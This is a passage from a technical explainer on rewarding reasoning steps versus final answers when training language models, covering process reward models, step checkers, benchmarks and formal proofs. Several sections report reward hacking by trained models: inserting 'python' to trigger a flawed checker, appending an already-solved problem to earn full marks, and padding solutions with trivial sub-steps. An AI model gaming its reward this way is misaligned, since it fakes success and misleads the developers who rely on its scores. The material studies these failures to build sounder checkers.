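OpenAI's experiment the following year used a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) used competition-style problems from the MATH dataset and models built on GPT-4. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and OpenAI released the labels as PRM800K. To get more from each label, the researchers mostly chose solutions that their current process reward model rated highly despite a wrong answer.

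In the main test, one fixed model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and a reward model picked one solution per problem. The process reward model's pick had the correct final answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. The gap widened as the number of solutions grew.

Lightman and colleagues showed that step labels produce a better selector of right answers. They did not test whether rewarding steps makes a model reason soundly, though people sometimes take the result as evidence that it does. They deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the model that wrote the solutions never trained on the step scores. They also graded each selected solution by its final answer, so a solution that reached the right answer through invalid steps counted as a success. They did not measure how many of the selected solutions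 contained such steps.

The main test was uneven even as a comparison of selectors, because the outcome reward model trained on about ten times as many solutions, drawn at random, while the process reward model trained on specially chosen ones. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model replaced the human labeller. They trained three sets of small reward models on identical solutions. One set learned from the large model's label for each step, another from its single label for the whole solution, and the third from a check of the final answer.

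Training on step verdicts worked best at every amount of data. Training on whole-solution verdicts also worked better than training on the answer check, because the answer check marks a solution as correct even when faulty reasoning led to the right answer. Step labels therefore help both by locating the mistake and by not rewarding lucky answers. The experiment's weakness is that it treats the large model's verdicts as the truth.

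The process reward model also did better on recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics. Across 234 questions, it picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. On calculus, the outcome reward model did worse than majority voting, at 68.9% against 80.0%.

### Why developers turned to answer checks

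RLVR became a standard part of training from DeepSeek R1 onwards, according to *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek's researchers first trained a model called R1-Zero with no worked examples. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question. Each solution earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and answer between the right markers. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

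The researchers had also tried process reward models, and they list three difficulties. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a single step. It is also hard to decide whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, they write that using a learned reward model leads to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to produce text that scores well without being good. Retraining the reward model to keep up takes computing power and complicates the rest of training. For the same reason, they didn't use a learned outcome reward model on reasoning tasks either.

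Another reason they did not reward the steps is that they suspected human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

This seems to conflict with the 2022 results, where training on a reward model's scores worked better than training on answers. The amount of training probably explains much of the difference. Uesato and colleagues ran at most five rounds, which gave the model little time to exploit errors in the scorer. R1-Zero was trained for thousands of updates, and longer training is more likely to find outputs that a scorer wrongly rates highly.

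DeepSeek explains why its attempt failed but gives no figures, and its researchers say the failure doesn't show that process reward models can't work. They found these models useful for choosing among finished solutions, the use that Lightman and colleagues tested. The finished R1 model later answered 97.3% of the same 500 MATH problems correctly in a single attempt. That result made answer checks look effective, but R1 was a different and newer model, and the figure again counts only final answers.

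Because its steps were unsupervised, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the researchers added thousands of readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language, although that reward slightly lowered performance.

### A theorem about learning from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from a single score at the end of a long solution does not take far more data than learning from a score for each step. Part of the case for step rewards had been that it should, because a single score seems to carry much less information.

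In their setting, a solution has $H$ steps. At step $h$ the solver is in a state $s_h$, takes an action $a_h$ and earns a true reward $r^*(s_h, a_h)$. With process supervision the learner sees every one of these rewards. With outcome supervision it sees only their sum,

$$R = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r^*(s_h, a_h).$$

The learner works from a fixed set of past solutions, which an older policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$ produced (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). It looks for a step-reward function $\hat r$ whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. It can then hand $\hat r$ to any algorithm that needs step rewards. The theorem limits how misleading $\hat r$ can be about a new policy $\pi$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

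$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi, \pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{|\mathcal D|}}.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the average total true reward that $\pi$ earns, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the average total according to the fitted rewards, $|\mathcal D|$ is the number of past solutions, and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration. The sign $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The coverage term $C_{\text{sa}}$ is the largest factor by which $\pi$ visits any state-action pair more often than the old policy did.

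If coverage stays the same, doubling the number of steps means the learner needs about eight times as much data to reach the same accuracy. This growth is polynomial, whereas earlier analyses had suggested that the data needed could grow exponentially with the number of steps.

The fitted rewards might be too high early in a solution and too low later, so that the errors cancel and the totals still match. The proof addresses this by relying on different solutions passing through the same state. If many beginnings lead into one state and many endings lead out of it, errors that vary from one beginning to another can't cancel against every ending.

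Written reasoning rarely has this structure. Suppose that a solution consists of 20 choices between A and B, that the old policy flipped a coin each time, and that the new policy always picks A. If the state records only which step the solver has reached, the new policy takes each action at most twice as often as the old one did, so $C_{\text{sa}} = 2$. If the state records all the earlier choices, the last state contains the whole solution. The old policy chose A all 20 times in only one of every $2^{20}$ attempts on average, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is about a million. A language model's state is all the text so far, as in the second case. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing training on preferences, that their coverage term then essentially becomes coverage of whole solutions. Their result therefore loses most of its reassurance for language models.

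The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the data are fixed in advance. In RLVR, however, the model keeps generating new attempts. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies that situation and gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from totals when coverage is good. But it also constructs a two-step problem in which learning from totals takes exponentially many attempts in $d$, the number of dimensions of the reward function, while learning from step rewards takes roughly $d^2$.

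It matters, too, whether the learner sees a sum or just a pass or fail. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) analyses what happens when a solution of length $H$ is divided into $m$ segments and each segment gets its own feedback. With sums, extra segments barely help. With pass-or-fail feedback, the bounds on the learner's losses depend on

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

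where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for a step. If $H r_{\max} = 10$, this factor is about 148 for one segment and about 2.7 for five. An answer check is pass-or-fail.

The larger omission is that the theorem gives no reason to expect answer rewards to produce valid steps. Both kinds of supervision in the theorem have the same goal, the total reward. If we define a step's reward as its validity, the total is the number of valid steps, which an answer check doesn't measure. For example, the annotators' rule marks only one of the face-mask response's three lines as correct, but the answer check gives the response full marks. We could instead make the step rewards add up to the answer check by giving 0 to every line except a correct final answer. The theorem's setup would then fit, but its conclusion would cover only the correctness of answers.

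Many developers estimate a step's value by letting a model finish the solution many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the change in the chance of success leads to the same best policy as rewarding the outcome, while rewarding the chance itself can lead to a worse one. If a solution already has a 90% chance of success, a line that leaves it at 90% gets a reward of 0 under the first scheme and 0.9 under the second. A model could therefore increase its total reward under the second scheme by adding unnecessary lines. Neither scheme would penalise "there are 2 days in a day" unless the sentence made the right answer less likely.

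### Controlled comparisons since 2025

Synthetic problems allow the cleanest tests because the program that generates a problem can also supply every correct step. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes models trained on arithmetic problems with 11 to 14 operations and tested on problems with 15 to 20. Adding exact step checks to the answer reward raised success on a single attempt by 4–5% and reduced structural errors in the reasoning. A blend with weight 0.2 on the answer and 0.8 on the steps worked well, and so did a stricter rule that rewards the answer only if every step is valid.

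*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different combination in its own synthetic world of people, objects and events. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a right answer earns 0.2, plus another 0.8 if the whole trace is correct. These formulas score flawed work very differently, as a ten-step solution shows, assuming the step score in the blend is the share of valid steps.

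| Ten-step solution | Answer only | Blend | Answer counts only if all steps are valid | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all steps valid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right answer, one invalid step | 1 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong answer, one invalid step | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

The blend gives a flawed positive almost the same reward as a perfect solution, and it gives a wrong answer a fairly high reward. The strict rule avoids both problems but needs a nearly perfect checker. If a checker had an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each valid step, a sound ten-step solution would pass 82% of the time and a sound fifty-step solution only 36% of the time.

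Exact step rewards still don't guarantee that reasoning carries over to new conditions. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model (107 million parameters) on several kinds of task, including abductive reasoning, which here means inferring a missing event from observed states. In conditions that training didn't cover, the model was often worse at abductive reasoning after reinforcement learning than before. The decline was significant for six of the ten training mixtures they tested, even though most of the reward depended on the steps.

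The evidence is weaker on ordinary word problems. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, on GSM8K under several rewards. The model answered 63.7% of problems correctly with step rewards alone and 53.8% with answer rewards alone. The paper's results suggest that step rewards produced less valid reasoning, although its abstract claims they produced more.

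| Reward | Correct answers | Valid traces, on 45 questions |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.1% | 56% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 0.9 steps, 0.1 answer | 61.1% | 60% |

In this experiment, a step counted as correct if its calculation matched a number in the reference solution. That rewards matching the reference more than reasoning validly, and the model trained on it wrote long solutions that repeated and contradicted themselves. On the 45 questions, it earned a lower share of the step reward than the answer-trained model did, despite being trained on that reward, which makes the small sample look unreliable. Each condition had only one training run. The ten-point gain in accuracy is suggestive, but the figures for validity are too unreliable to support either side.

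A step reward can also be given for good habits instead of valid steps. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), agents learned to edit video, and a judging model rewarded behaviour such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on the result. When this reward had a fixed weight, the agents scored lower than agents trained only on answers on every type of task but one. After update 30, their process reward kept rising while their outcome reward fell. They may have used up their limited number of actions on inspecting and reflecting and then been unable to finish the job. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem while keeping the early guidance.

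Outside mathematics, rewarding only the final answer can make the reasoning behind it worse. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) studies models that compare two responses by writing down criteria, giving a verdict on each criterion and then choosing the better response. Training on the final choice alone could make that choice more accurate while the criteria drifted away from those of human judges and the individual verdicts got worse. Supervising the criteria and verdicts improved both and kept the final choice accurate. A language model matched the criteria and verdicts to human feedback, so the measurements include some of that model's errors. Still, this result is worse for answer rewards than the one from 2022, when further training on answers left the steps roughly unchanged.

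In these experiments, step rewards helped most where a program could check validity exactly, and did harm where the score measured something else, such as a matching number or a habit of reflection. The experiments differ in model size, task and length of training, so they can't show how much step rewards help in general.

### Matching the reward to the task

Uesato and colleagues suggest rewarding outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and rewarding the process otherwise. Rewarding outcomes suits chip design, because a developer can measure a layout's area and power consumption without knowing how to design one, whereas judging each design decision would take an expert. For a maths tutor, it makes sense to reward the steps, since the pupil is there to learn them.

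Completeness is the hard condition to meet in this rule. An answer key for arithmetic is reliable, but it is complete only if the working doesn't matter. At the 2022 error rates, the answer-trained model with a majority vote would get about 7,650 of 10,000 questions right, but about 1,500 of those solutions would contain an invalid step that the answer check misses. The imitating model, with a process reward model choosing among its solutions, would get about 8,600 right, and about 300 of those would contain an invalid step. Whether the 1,200 extra flawed solutions matter depends on what people use them for.

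A developer should judge the step checker as strictly as the answer check. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that process reward models are themselves learned, so they can be biased, miscalibrated or hacked. If only a learned step scorer is available, using it to choose among finished solutions is safer than training on its scores for a long time, because the model writing the solutions never learns to exploit the scorer. If a program can check steps exactly, rewarding an answer only when its steps pass is better. If no trustworthy answer check exists, step rewards can also weaken a model's incentive to tamper with its feedback.

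| Consideration | Reward answers when | Reward or check steps when |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the answer check | A key, a test suite or a measurement settles whether the result is right | Wrong results often pass, or no check exists |
| Cost of labels | Answers are cheap and judging a step takes an expert | A program can check steps exactly, or the budget covers skilled labellers |
| Need to read the steps | Users want only the result and can test it themselves | Users must learn from the reasoning, audit it or follow it to its sources |
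| Cost of an undetected bad step | A bad step does no harm once the answer is right | Someone will reuse the step, or rely on the same reasoning in a case with no answer check |

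## Building a checker for reasoning steps

Rewarding or auditing reasoning steps requires a checker, which is usually a language model trained on steps labeled good or bad. Building one involves several decisions that affect what a high score means. The source of the labels matters most, because the labels that are easiest to collect don't measure whether a step is valid.

### Dividing a solution and defining an error

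Models usually leave a blank line between steps, so developers often split solutions there. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, found that this produced uneven steps. Some solutions had so many blank lines that individual steps were incomplete, while others put several inferences in one long paragraph. The researchers removed every line break, asked a language model to insert new ones between logically complete steps, and discarded any solution whose final answer changed during this process.

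They count a step as wrong if it contains a faulty calculation, an invalid deduction or a misunderstood concept, or if it omits a necessary condition or justification. A step can therefore count as wrong even when every sentence in it is true.

Steps after a mistake are hard to label. Suppose a solution finds $x = 2$ where the right value is 3, and then correctly adds 5 to get 7. The addition follows from the earlier steps, but its result is false. Researchers mostly avoid judging such steps individually. Uesato and colleagues marked everything after the first major mistake as incorrect, and Zheng and colleagues ask only where the first error is. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team delete the steps after the first error from their training data.

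### Where the labels come from

Step labels can come from people, from a language model acting as a judge, or from the answer key by an indirect route.

Even experts find the work hard. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics and still had to give them reference solutions. Three annotators checked each solution, and up to two more were added if the first three disagreed. The researchers kept a solution only if three annotators agreed on it, and discarded about 30% of solutions. Among those they kept from Omni-MATH, the hardest of their four problem sets, the first three annotators had agreed on 80% of the sound solutions but only 48% of the flawed ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, cites an estimate that about 20% of the labels in OpenAI's PRM800K are wrong.

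Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found a way to label steps without people. They cut a solution off after the step in question and have a model, the "completer", finish it $N$ times. A program compares each final answer $a_j$ with the answer key $a^*$. The soft label for the step is the share of continuations that succeed,

$$\hat{y}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*],$$

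where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes both versions as common.

Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way and trained a checker on the hard labels. DeepSeek-67B then generated 256 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and the checker picked a right answer for 47.0% of the problems, compared with 45.3% for an outcome reward model and 45.4% for a majority vote. They also used the checker's scores as step rewards to train Mistral-7B, which raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% after training on an outcome reward model's scores.

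Continuations use a lot of computing power. Running eight from every step of a 16-step solution takes 128. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how an earlier method, OmegaPRM, reduces this number by using binary search to find the first error. OmegaPRM tests the middle step first. If any continuation from that step succeeds, it searches the later half in the same way, and if none does, it searches the earlier half. A 16-step solution then needs about four tests, or 32 continuations.

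### A label that predicts success

A continuation label estimates

$$P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{question, steps so far, completer}).$$

The label is a forecast of future success. A stronger completer would raise it without changing the step or whether the step is valid.

The face-mask response shows the problem. After the model works out six masks a day and writes "there are 2 days in a day", the obvious next step is to multiply six by two. A completer could easily reach 12 in six of eight attempts, which would give the false sentence a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1. Both labels would be high because the sentence, though false, doesn't prevent the completer from reaching the correct answer.

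Valid steps can also get bad labels. Suppose a solution to a very hard problem opens correctly, but the completer can finish it only 10% of the time. The chance that all eight continuations fail is $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$, so this valid step has a 43% chance of a hard label of 0. An opening with a mistake that the completer corrects 10% of the time has the same chance. More continuations would give more precise estimates of both success rates, but wouldn't distinguish the valid opening from the mistaken one.

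### Training the checker and combining its scores

A checker usually starts as an ordinary language model. Developers replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, and train the model so that this number matches the label at the end of each step. To rank whole solutions, they must combine the step scores into a single score.

Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, write out the product rule. If $p_i$ is the probability that step $i$ is correct, the score for a solution with $K$ steps is

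$$S = \prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i.$$

Multiplying the scores of ten steps at 0.95 each gives $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. If each score $p_i$ is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones were, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct, even if the steps aren't independent. Another common rule uses the lowest step score, and the two rules can rank solutions differently.

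| Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Twenty steps at 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Three steps at 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The product ranks three doubtful steps slightly above ten fairly safe ones, while the minimum ranks the ten clearly higher. The product also depends on how the text is divided into steps. If someone cuts each of the ten steps in half, a well-calibrated checker should score each half at about 0.975, which keeps the product at 0.60. If the checker still scores each half at 0.95, the product falls to 0.36.

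Neither the product nor the minimum of the step scores suits a checker trained on continuation labels. If four steps in a row each score 0.75, the checker estimates a 0.75 chance that the solution will end correctly, but the product is 0.32. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for such checkers, while the product and the minimum worked better for checkers trained on labels from people or a judging model.

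Averaging over steps causes problems when the average becomes a training reward. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried a reward that gave 40% of its weight to the share of steps marked correct. The model learned to break simple operations into many trivial sub-steps. If two steps in ten are wrong, adding ten trivial correct ones raises the share from 0.8 to 0.9 without fixing either error. With another formula that divided the reward by the number of steps, the model wrote its whole solution as a single step.

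A developer may also want to know when a checker's verdict is uncertain. Ye and colleagues had a large model write ten separate critiques of each step and measured how evenly its verdicts were divided. By this measure, a wrong verdict was more uncertain than a right one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That helps a little in deciding which steps to send to a person, but it would miss many wrong verdicts.

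### Measuring whether it finds the first error

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench to test checkers directly. It contains 3,400 solutions from twelve models, to problems ranging from grade-school to Olympiad level. For each solution, the checker must identify the first wrong step or report that there isn't one. In one problem, the task is to find a whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 with $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. The model that wrote the solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then writes that $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta)$. This is false, since the cosines of 30° and 150° have opposite signs, so the checker should identify that step as the first error.

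The test reports the accuracy $a$ on flawed solutions and the accuracy $b$ on sound ones through their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A checker that approves everything has $a = 0$ and so an $F_1$ of 0. A checker trained on PRM800K located the error in 29.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions and approved 86.1% of the sound ones, which gives an $F_1$ of 44.3.

The annotations also show why continuation labels get worse as problems get harder. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, so a right answer to a harder problem is weaker evidence that the steps before it are correct.

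Zhang and colleagues compared label sources by training similar checkers on each. They used the same 860,000 solutions for their own continuation labels and for the judging model's labels. The last column gives the share of right answers, averaged across seven sets of problems, when the checker picked one of eight solutions.

| Source of labels | Solutions | $F_1$, GSM8K | $F_1$, Omni-MATH | $F_1$, average | Right answers picked |
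|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, from Wang and colleagues | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations, from Zhang and colleagues | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A judging model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The human labels were the best for finding errors, even though there were far fewer of them and they covered only one of the four problem sets. Continuation labels did well on easy problems and badly on hard ones. The order nearly reverses in the last column, but the differences there are small, and a simple majority vote scored 66.2%, higher than all four checkers. Picking right answers is also a poor test of a step checker, because a checker that correctly rejects a flawed solution loses a point if the solution's answer was right.

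The researchers also looked only at solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, where a forecast of success should fail to reveal the error. The checker trained on Wang and colleagues' labels found the error in 3.8% of these solutions, and the one trained on human labels found it in 38.2%. These figures are averages over four problem sets, one of which had only seven such cases. Several publicly available checkers gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so they were largely scoring the answer.

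Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to keep a solution only if the continuation labels and the judging model agreed on where the error was, which left about 40% of the data. In a first trial, a checker trained on this smaller set did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. They then built a larger set the same way, and the two checkers they released averaged 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench.

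### Checkers that write out their reasoning

A checker that outputs only a number has to judge each step in a single pass, whereas a language model can write a critique before giving a verdict. When Zheng and colleagues prompted general models to do this in 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini averaged 87.9 on ProcessBench, while the best of the trained step scorers they compared averaged 56.5.

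Rahman and colleagues trained two small checkers, one that wrote a critique of each step and one that gave only verdicts. To label the steps, they had a larger model review each solution 16 times and took the majority verdict on each step. These labels matched the researchers' own on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single review. Training on them also produced a better checker than training on reviews written with access to the answer key, because a reviewer who knows the answer tends to excuse bad steps that lead to it.

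Writing critiques didn't help the small checker find errors. It scored 65.7 on ProcessBench, while the checker that gave only verdicts scored 67.5. But the checker that wrote critiques was more useful as a source of rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks after training on its verdicts, compared with 44.1% using the verdict-only checker and 43.9% using the answer key. The gain over the answer key is only tentative evidence that the checker's rewards are better, because Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct over half of the problems in one of those benchmarks from their opening words, so it had probably seen them before.

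The checker was also easy to fool when it wrote critiques. Before the researchers restricted the format, the model being trained learned to append an unrelated problem it had already solved. The checker graded the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real tasks fell almost to zero.

Fan, Cong and colleagues train a checker without being given any step labels in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026). The model writes a critique, then its own label for each step, and finally a verdict on whether the solution's answer is right. It earns a reward only for a correct verdict. The idea is that a model often has to find the mistake to get the verdict right. In their example, a solution gives $0^{(5^{6431564})} = 1$ on the grounds that any positive integer to the power 0 is 1. The model writes in its critique that 0 is the base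 here, not the exponent, and so marks the answer wrong.

With only 3,200 solutions and no step labels, this training raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. That is higher than Zhang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter checker and a little below o1-mini. Fan and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison with *SCAN* (2025), a method for cleaning up continuation labels. Starting from the same non-reasoning model, their method reached 77.7 and SCAN reached 61.7. When the model gave labels without writing a critique first, the same training improved its score by only 0.7 points.

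They support the result with an inequality. Let $Z$ be the critique, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ whether the answer is right, and $R$ what the model has computed before it starts writing. Then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

The left side is the amount of information the critique contains about the step labels. On the right, $H(D \mid R)$ is how uncertain the answer's correctness is beforehand, $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty corresponding to the verdict's error rate $P_e$, and $H(D \mid Y, R)$ is the uncertainty that would remain if the model knew every step label. Suppose half the solutions are right, the model can't tell which before writing the critique, and valid steps always go with right answers and invalid steps with wrong ones. With a 10% error rate, the critique must contain at least $1 - 0.47 - 0 = 0.53$ bits about the step labels.

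Flawed positives weaken this guarantee. Suppose instead that half the solutions are fully valid and that half of the flawed ones still reach the right answer. The bound becomes $0.81 - 0.47 - 0.50$, which is negative and so guarantees nothing. Even a positive bound applies only to the information in the critique, not to whether the step labels written after it are right.

The experiments showed the same weakness. During training, one older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept getting better at judging whether solutions were correct, but its ability to locate errors peaked and then declined. It had apparently learned to tell that a solution was wrong without finding where. The method helped less with records of AI agents using tools, where accuracy at finding the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, and then there may be no wrong step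 to find.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), from the same month, concludes that step annotations are still particularly important for ProcessBench. Fan and colleagues' result is a strong counterexample, at least for checkers that write out their reasoning and start from a model that already reasons well in writing.

### How a checker's errors affect training

A checker can accept bad work or reject good work. Gupta and Joshi write $\rho^+$ for the rate of wrong acceptances and $\rho^-$ for the rate of wrong rejections. If the errors are random, the average difference in reward between good and bad work shrinks from 1 to

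$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

On one set of competition problems, a rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so $J$ was about 0.90. A language model doing the same job accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so $J$ was about 0.50. Training can still work with a weak signal if the errors are random. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the trained model's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without the reversals.

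Errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more damage. In another experiment, the checker wrongly accepted responses that contained the word "python". The model learned to include the word, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when it was trained with a clean checker. So a checker's average accuracy on a fixed test such as ProcessBench is weak evidence of how it will work as a reward, because training effectively searches for the cases where the checker fails.

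Using several checkers helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, acting as judges, were together worth about two independent votes.

### Comparing claims with known facts

Some steps make claims that an ordinary program can check by lookup or calculation, without a learned judge. Kim, Wang and colleagues (May 2026) built a checker of this kind for chess in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*. They first trained models on 10,000 examples with a fixed layout that lists what each candidate move captures, whether it gives check, how the game might continue and how likely the player is to win. A program extracts each claim and compares it with the rules of chess or the analysis of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. The reward combines the quality of the chosen move with the accuracy of the claims,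 and gives more weight to the kinds of claim that the model still gets wrong.

The researchers compared this with rewarding only the move, starting from the same trained layout. They also tried a version on GSM8K, where the program recalculated each sum and checked whether the final answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning.

| Model and task | Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome reward only | Outcome and claims |
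|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chess | Best move found | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| | Average error in claimed chance of winning | 0.310 | 0.452 | 0.218 |
| | Chose the move it rated highest | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | Right answer | 44.6% | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| | Correct sums | 63.8% | 65.8% | 90.5% |
| | Answer matched the reasoning | 82.1% | 62.1% | 88.9% |

Rewarding only the outcome made the models better at the task but worse at describing the position and following their own reasoning. A second chess model, based on Llama, chose the move it had rated highest only 31.2% of the time. Scoring the models' claims as part of the reward largely fixed this without reducing accuracy.

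This kind of checker is limited because someone has to decide in advance which claims to check. The face-mask response would pass both GSM8K checks because its arithmetic is correct (3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12) and its final answer matches the 12 in its working. The program would ignore "There are 2 days in a day" because it isn't a calculation. True claims can also be irrelevant, and a list of accurate facts about a chess position isn't an argument for a move.

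### Proofs

A mathematical task such as "prove that there are infinitely many primes" has no final answer to compare with an answer key, so a grader has to read the steps of the proof.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, with such a grader. The grader reads a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, lists its faults and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound overall but has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. DeepSeek's researchers first rewarded the grader for matching human experts' scores. But it could earn this reward with flawed positives of its own, by giving a bad proof the right score while listing faults that weren't there. So they trained a second grader to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score, and made its judgement part of the first grader's reward. The proof-writing model trained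 with this grader scored 118 out of 120 on the problems of the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, using a large amount of computation for each problem. The grader is still a learned judge, however, and can miss a gap in a persuasive proof.

Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, removes this kind of judgement. Every inference must follow by fixed rules from definitions, stated assumptions or earlier results, and a small program called the kernel checks each one, regardless of how fluent the writing is. To use "there are 2 days in a day", an author would have to prove it or openly list it as an assumption.

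The kernel certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement. Gupta and Joshi point out that it doesn't certify that this statement expresses the intended problem. For example, someone might mistakenly formalise a theorem as about whole numbers greater than 5 and less than 3. No such numbers exist, so any conclusion about them is provable, and the kernel will correctly accept the proof even though the theorem is worthless. An audit of five collections of Lean problems reported 4,833 findings, including empty statements like this one and unprovable statements.

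When a conjecture is famous, people can check its statement carefully. The local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found a proof on 18 October 2026, and a Lean version followed the next day. OpenAI published both on 26 October, according to *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). To rely on the result, a reader has to trust Lean's kernel and confirm that the formal definitions and the final statement match what mathematicians mean by the conjecture. This takes far less work than following the proof and doesn't require trusting OpenAI or its model.

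The checked proof therefore gives every reader grounds for the theorem, though on Hila's view only those who follow the argument have the reasons themselves. It doesn't show how the model found the result, because the kernel would accept the same file whether the model had worked the argument out step by step or assembled it after thousands of failed attempts. The formal steps can't have led the model to the proof, because the Lean version came a day later.

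## Handling correct answers reached by invalid steps

A flawed positive reaches the right answer through an invalid step. Rewarding it like any other correct rollout makes that step more likely, but if the developer treats it as a failure, the model may learn nothing from a hard question on which it never does better. The harm done by rewarding answers alone depends partly on how the training algorithm turns rewards into changes in the model.

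### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

For RLVR, the usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls the dominant one in the field. The model writes a group of $G$ rollouts for the same question, and each rollout earns a reward $R_i$. GRPO then gives each rollout an "advantage",

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)},$$

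where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well the model should do, whereas GRPO just uses the group's average.

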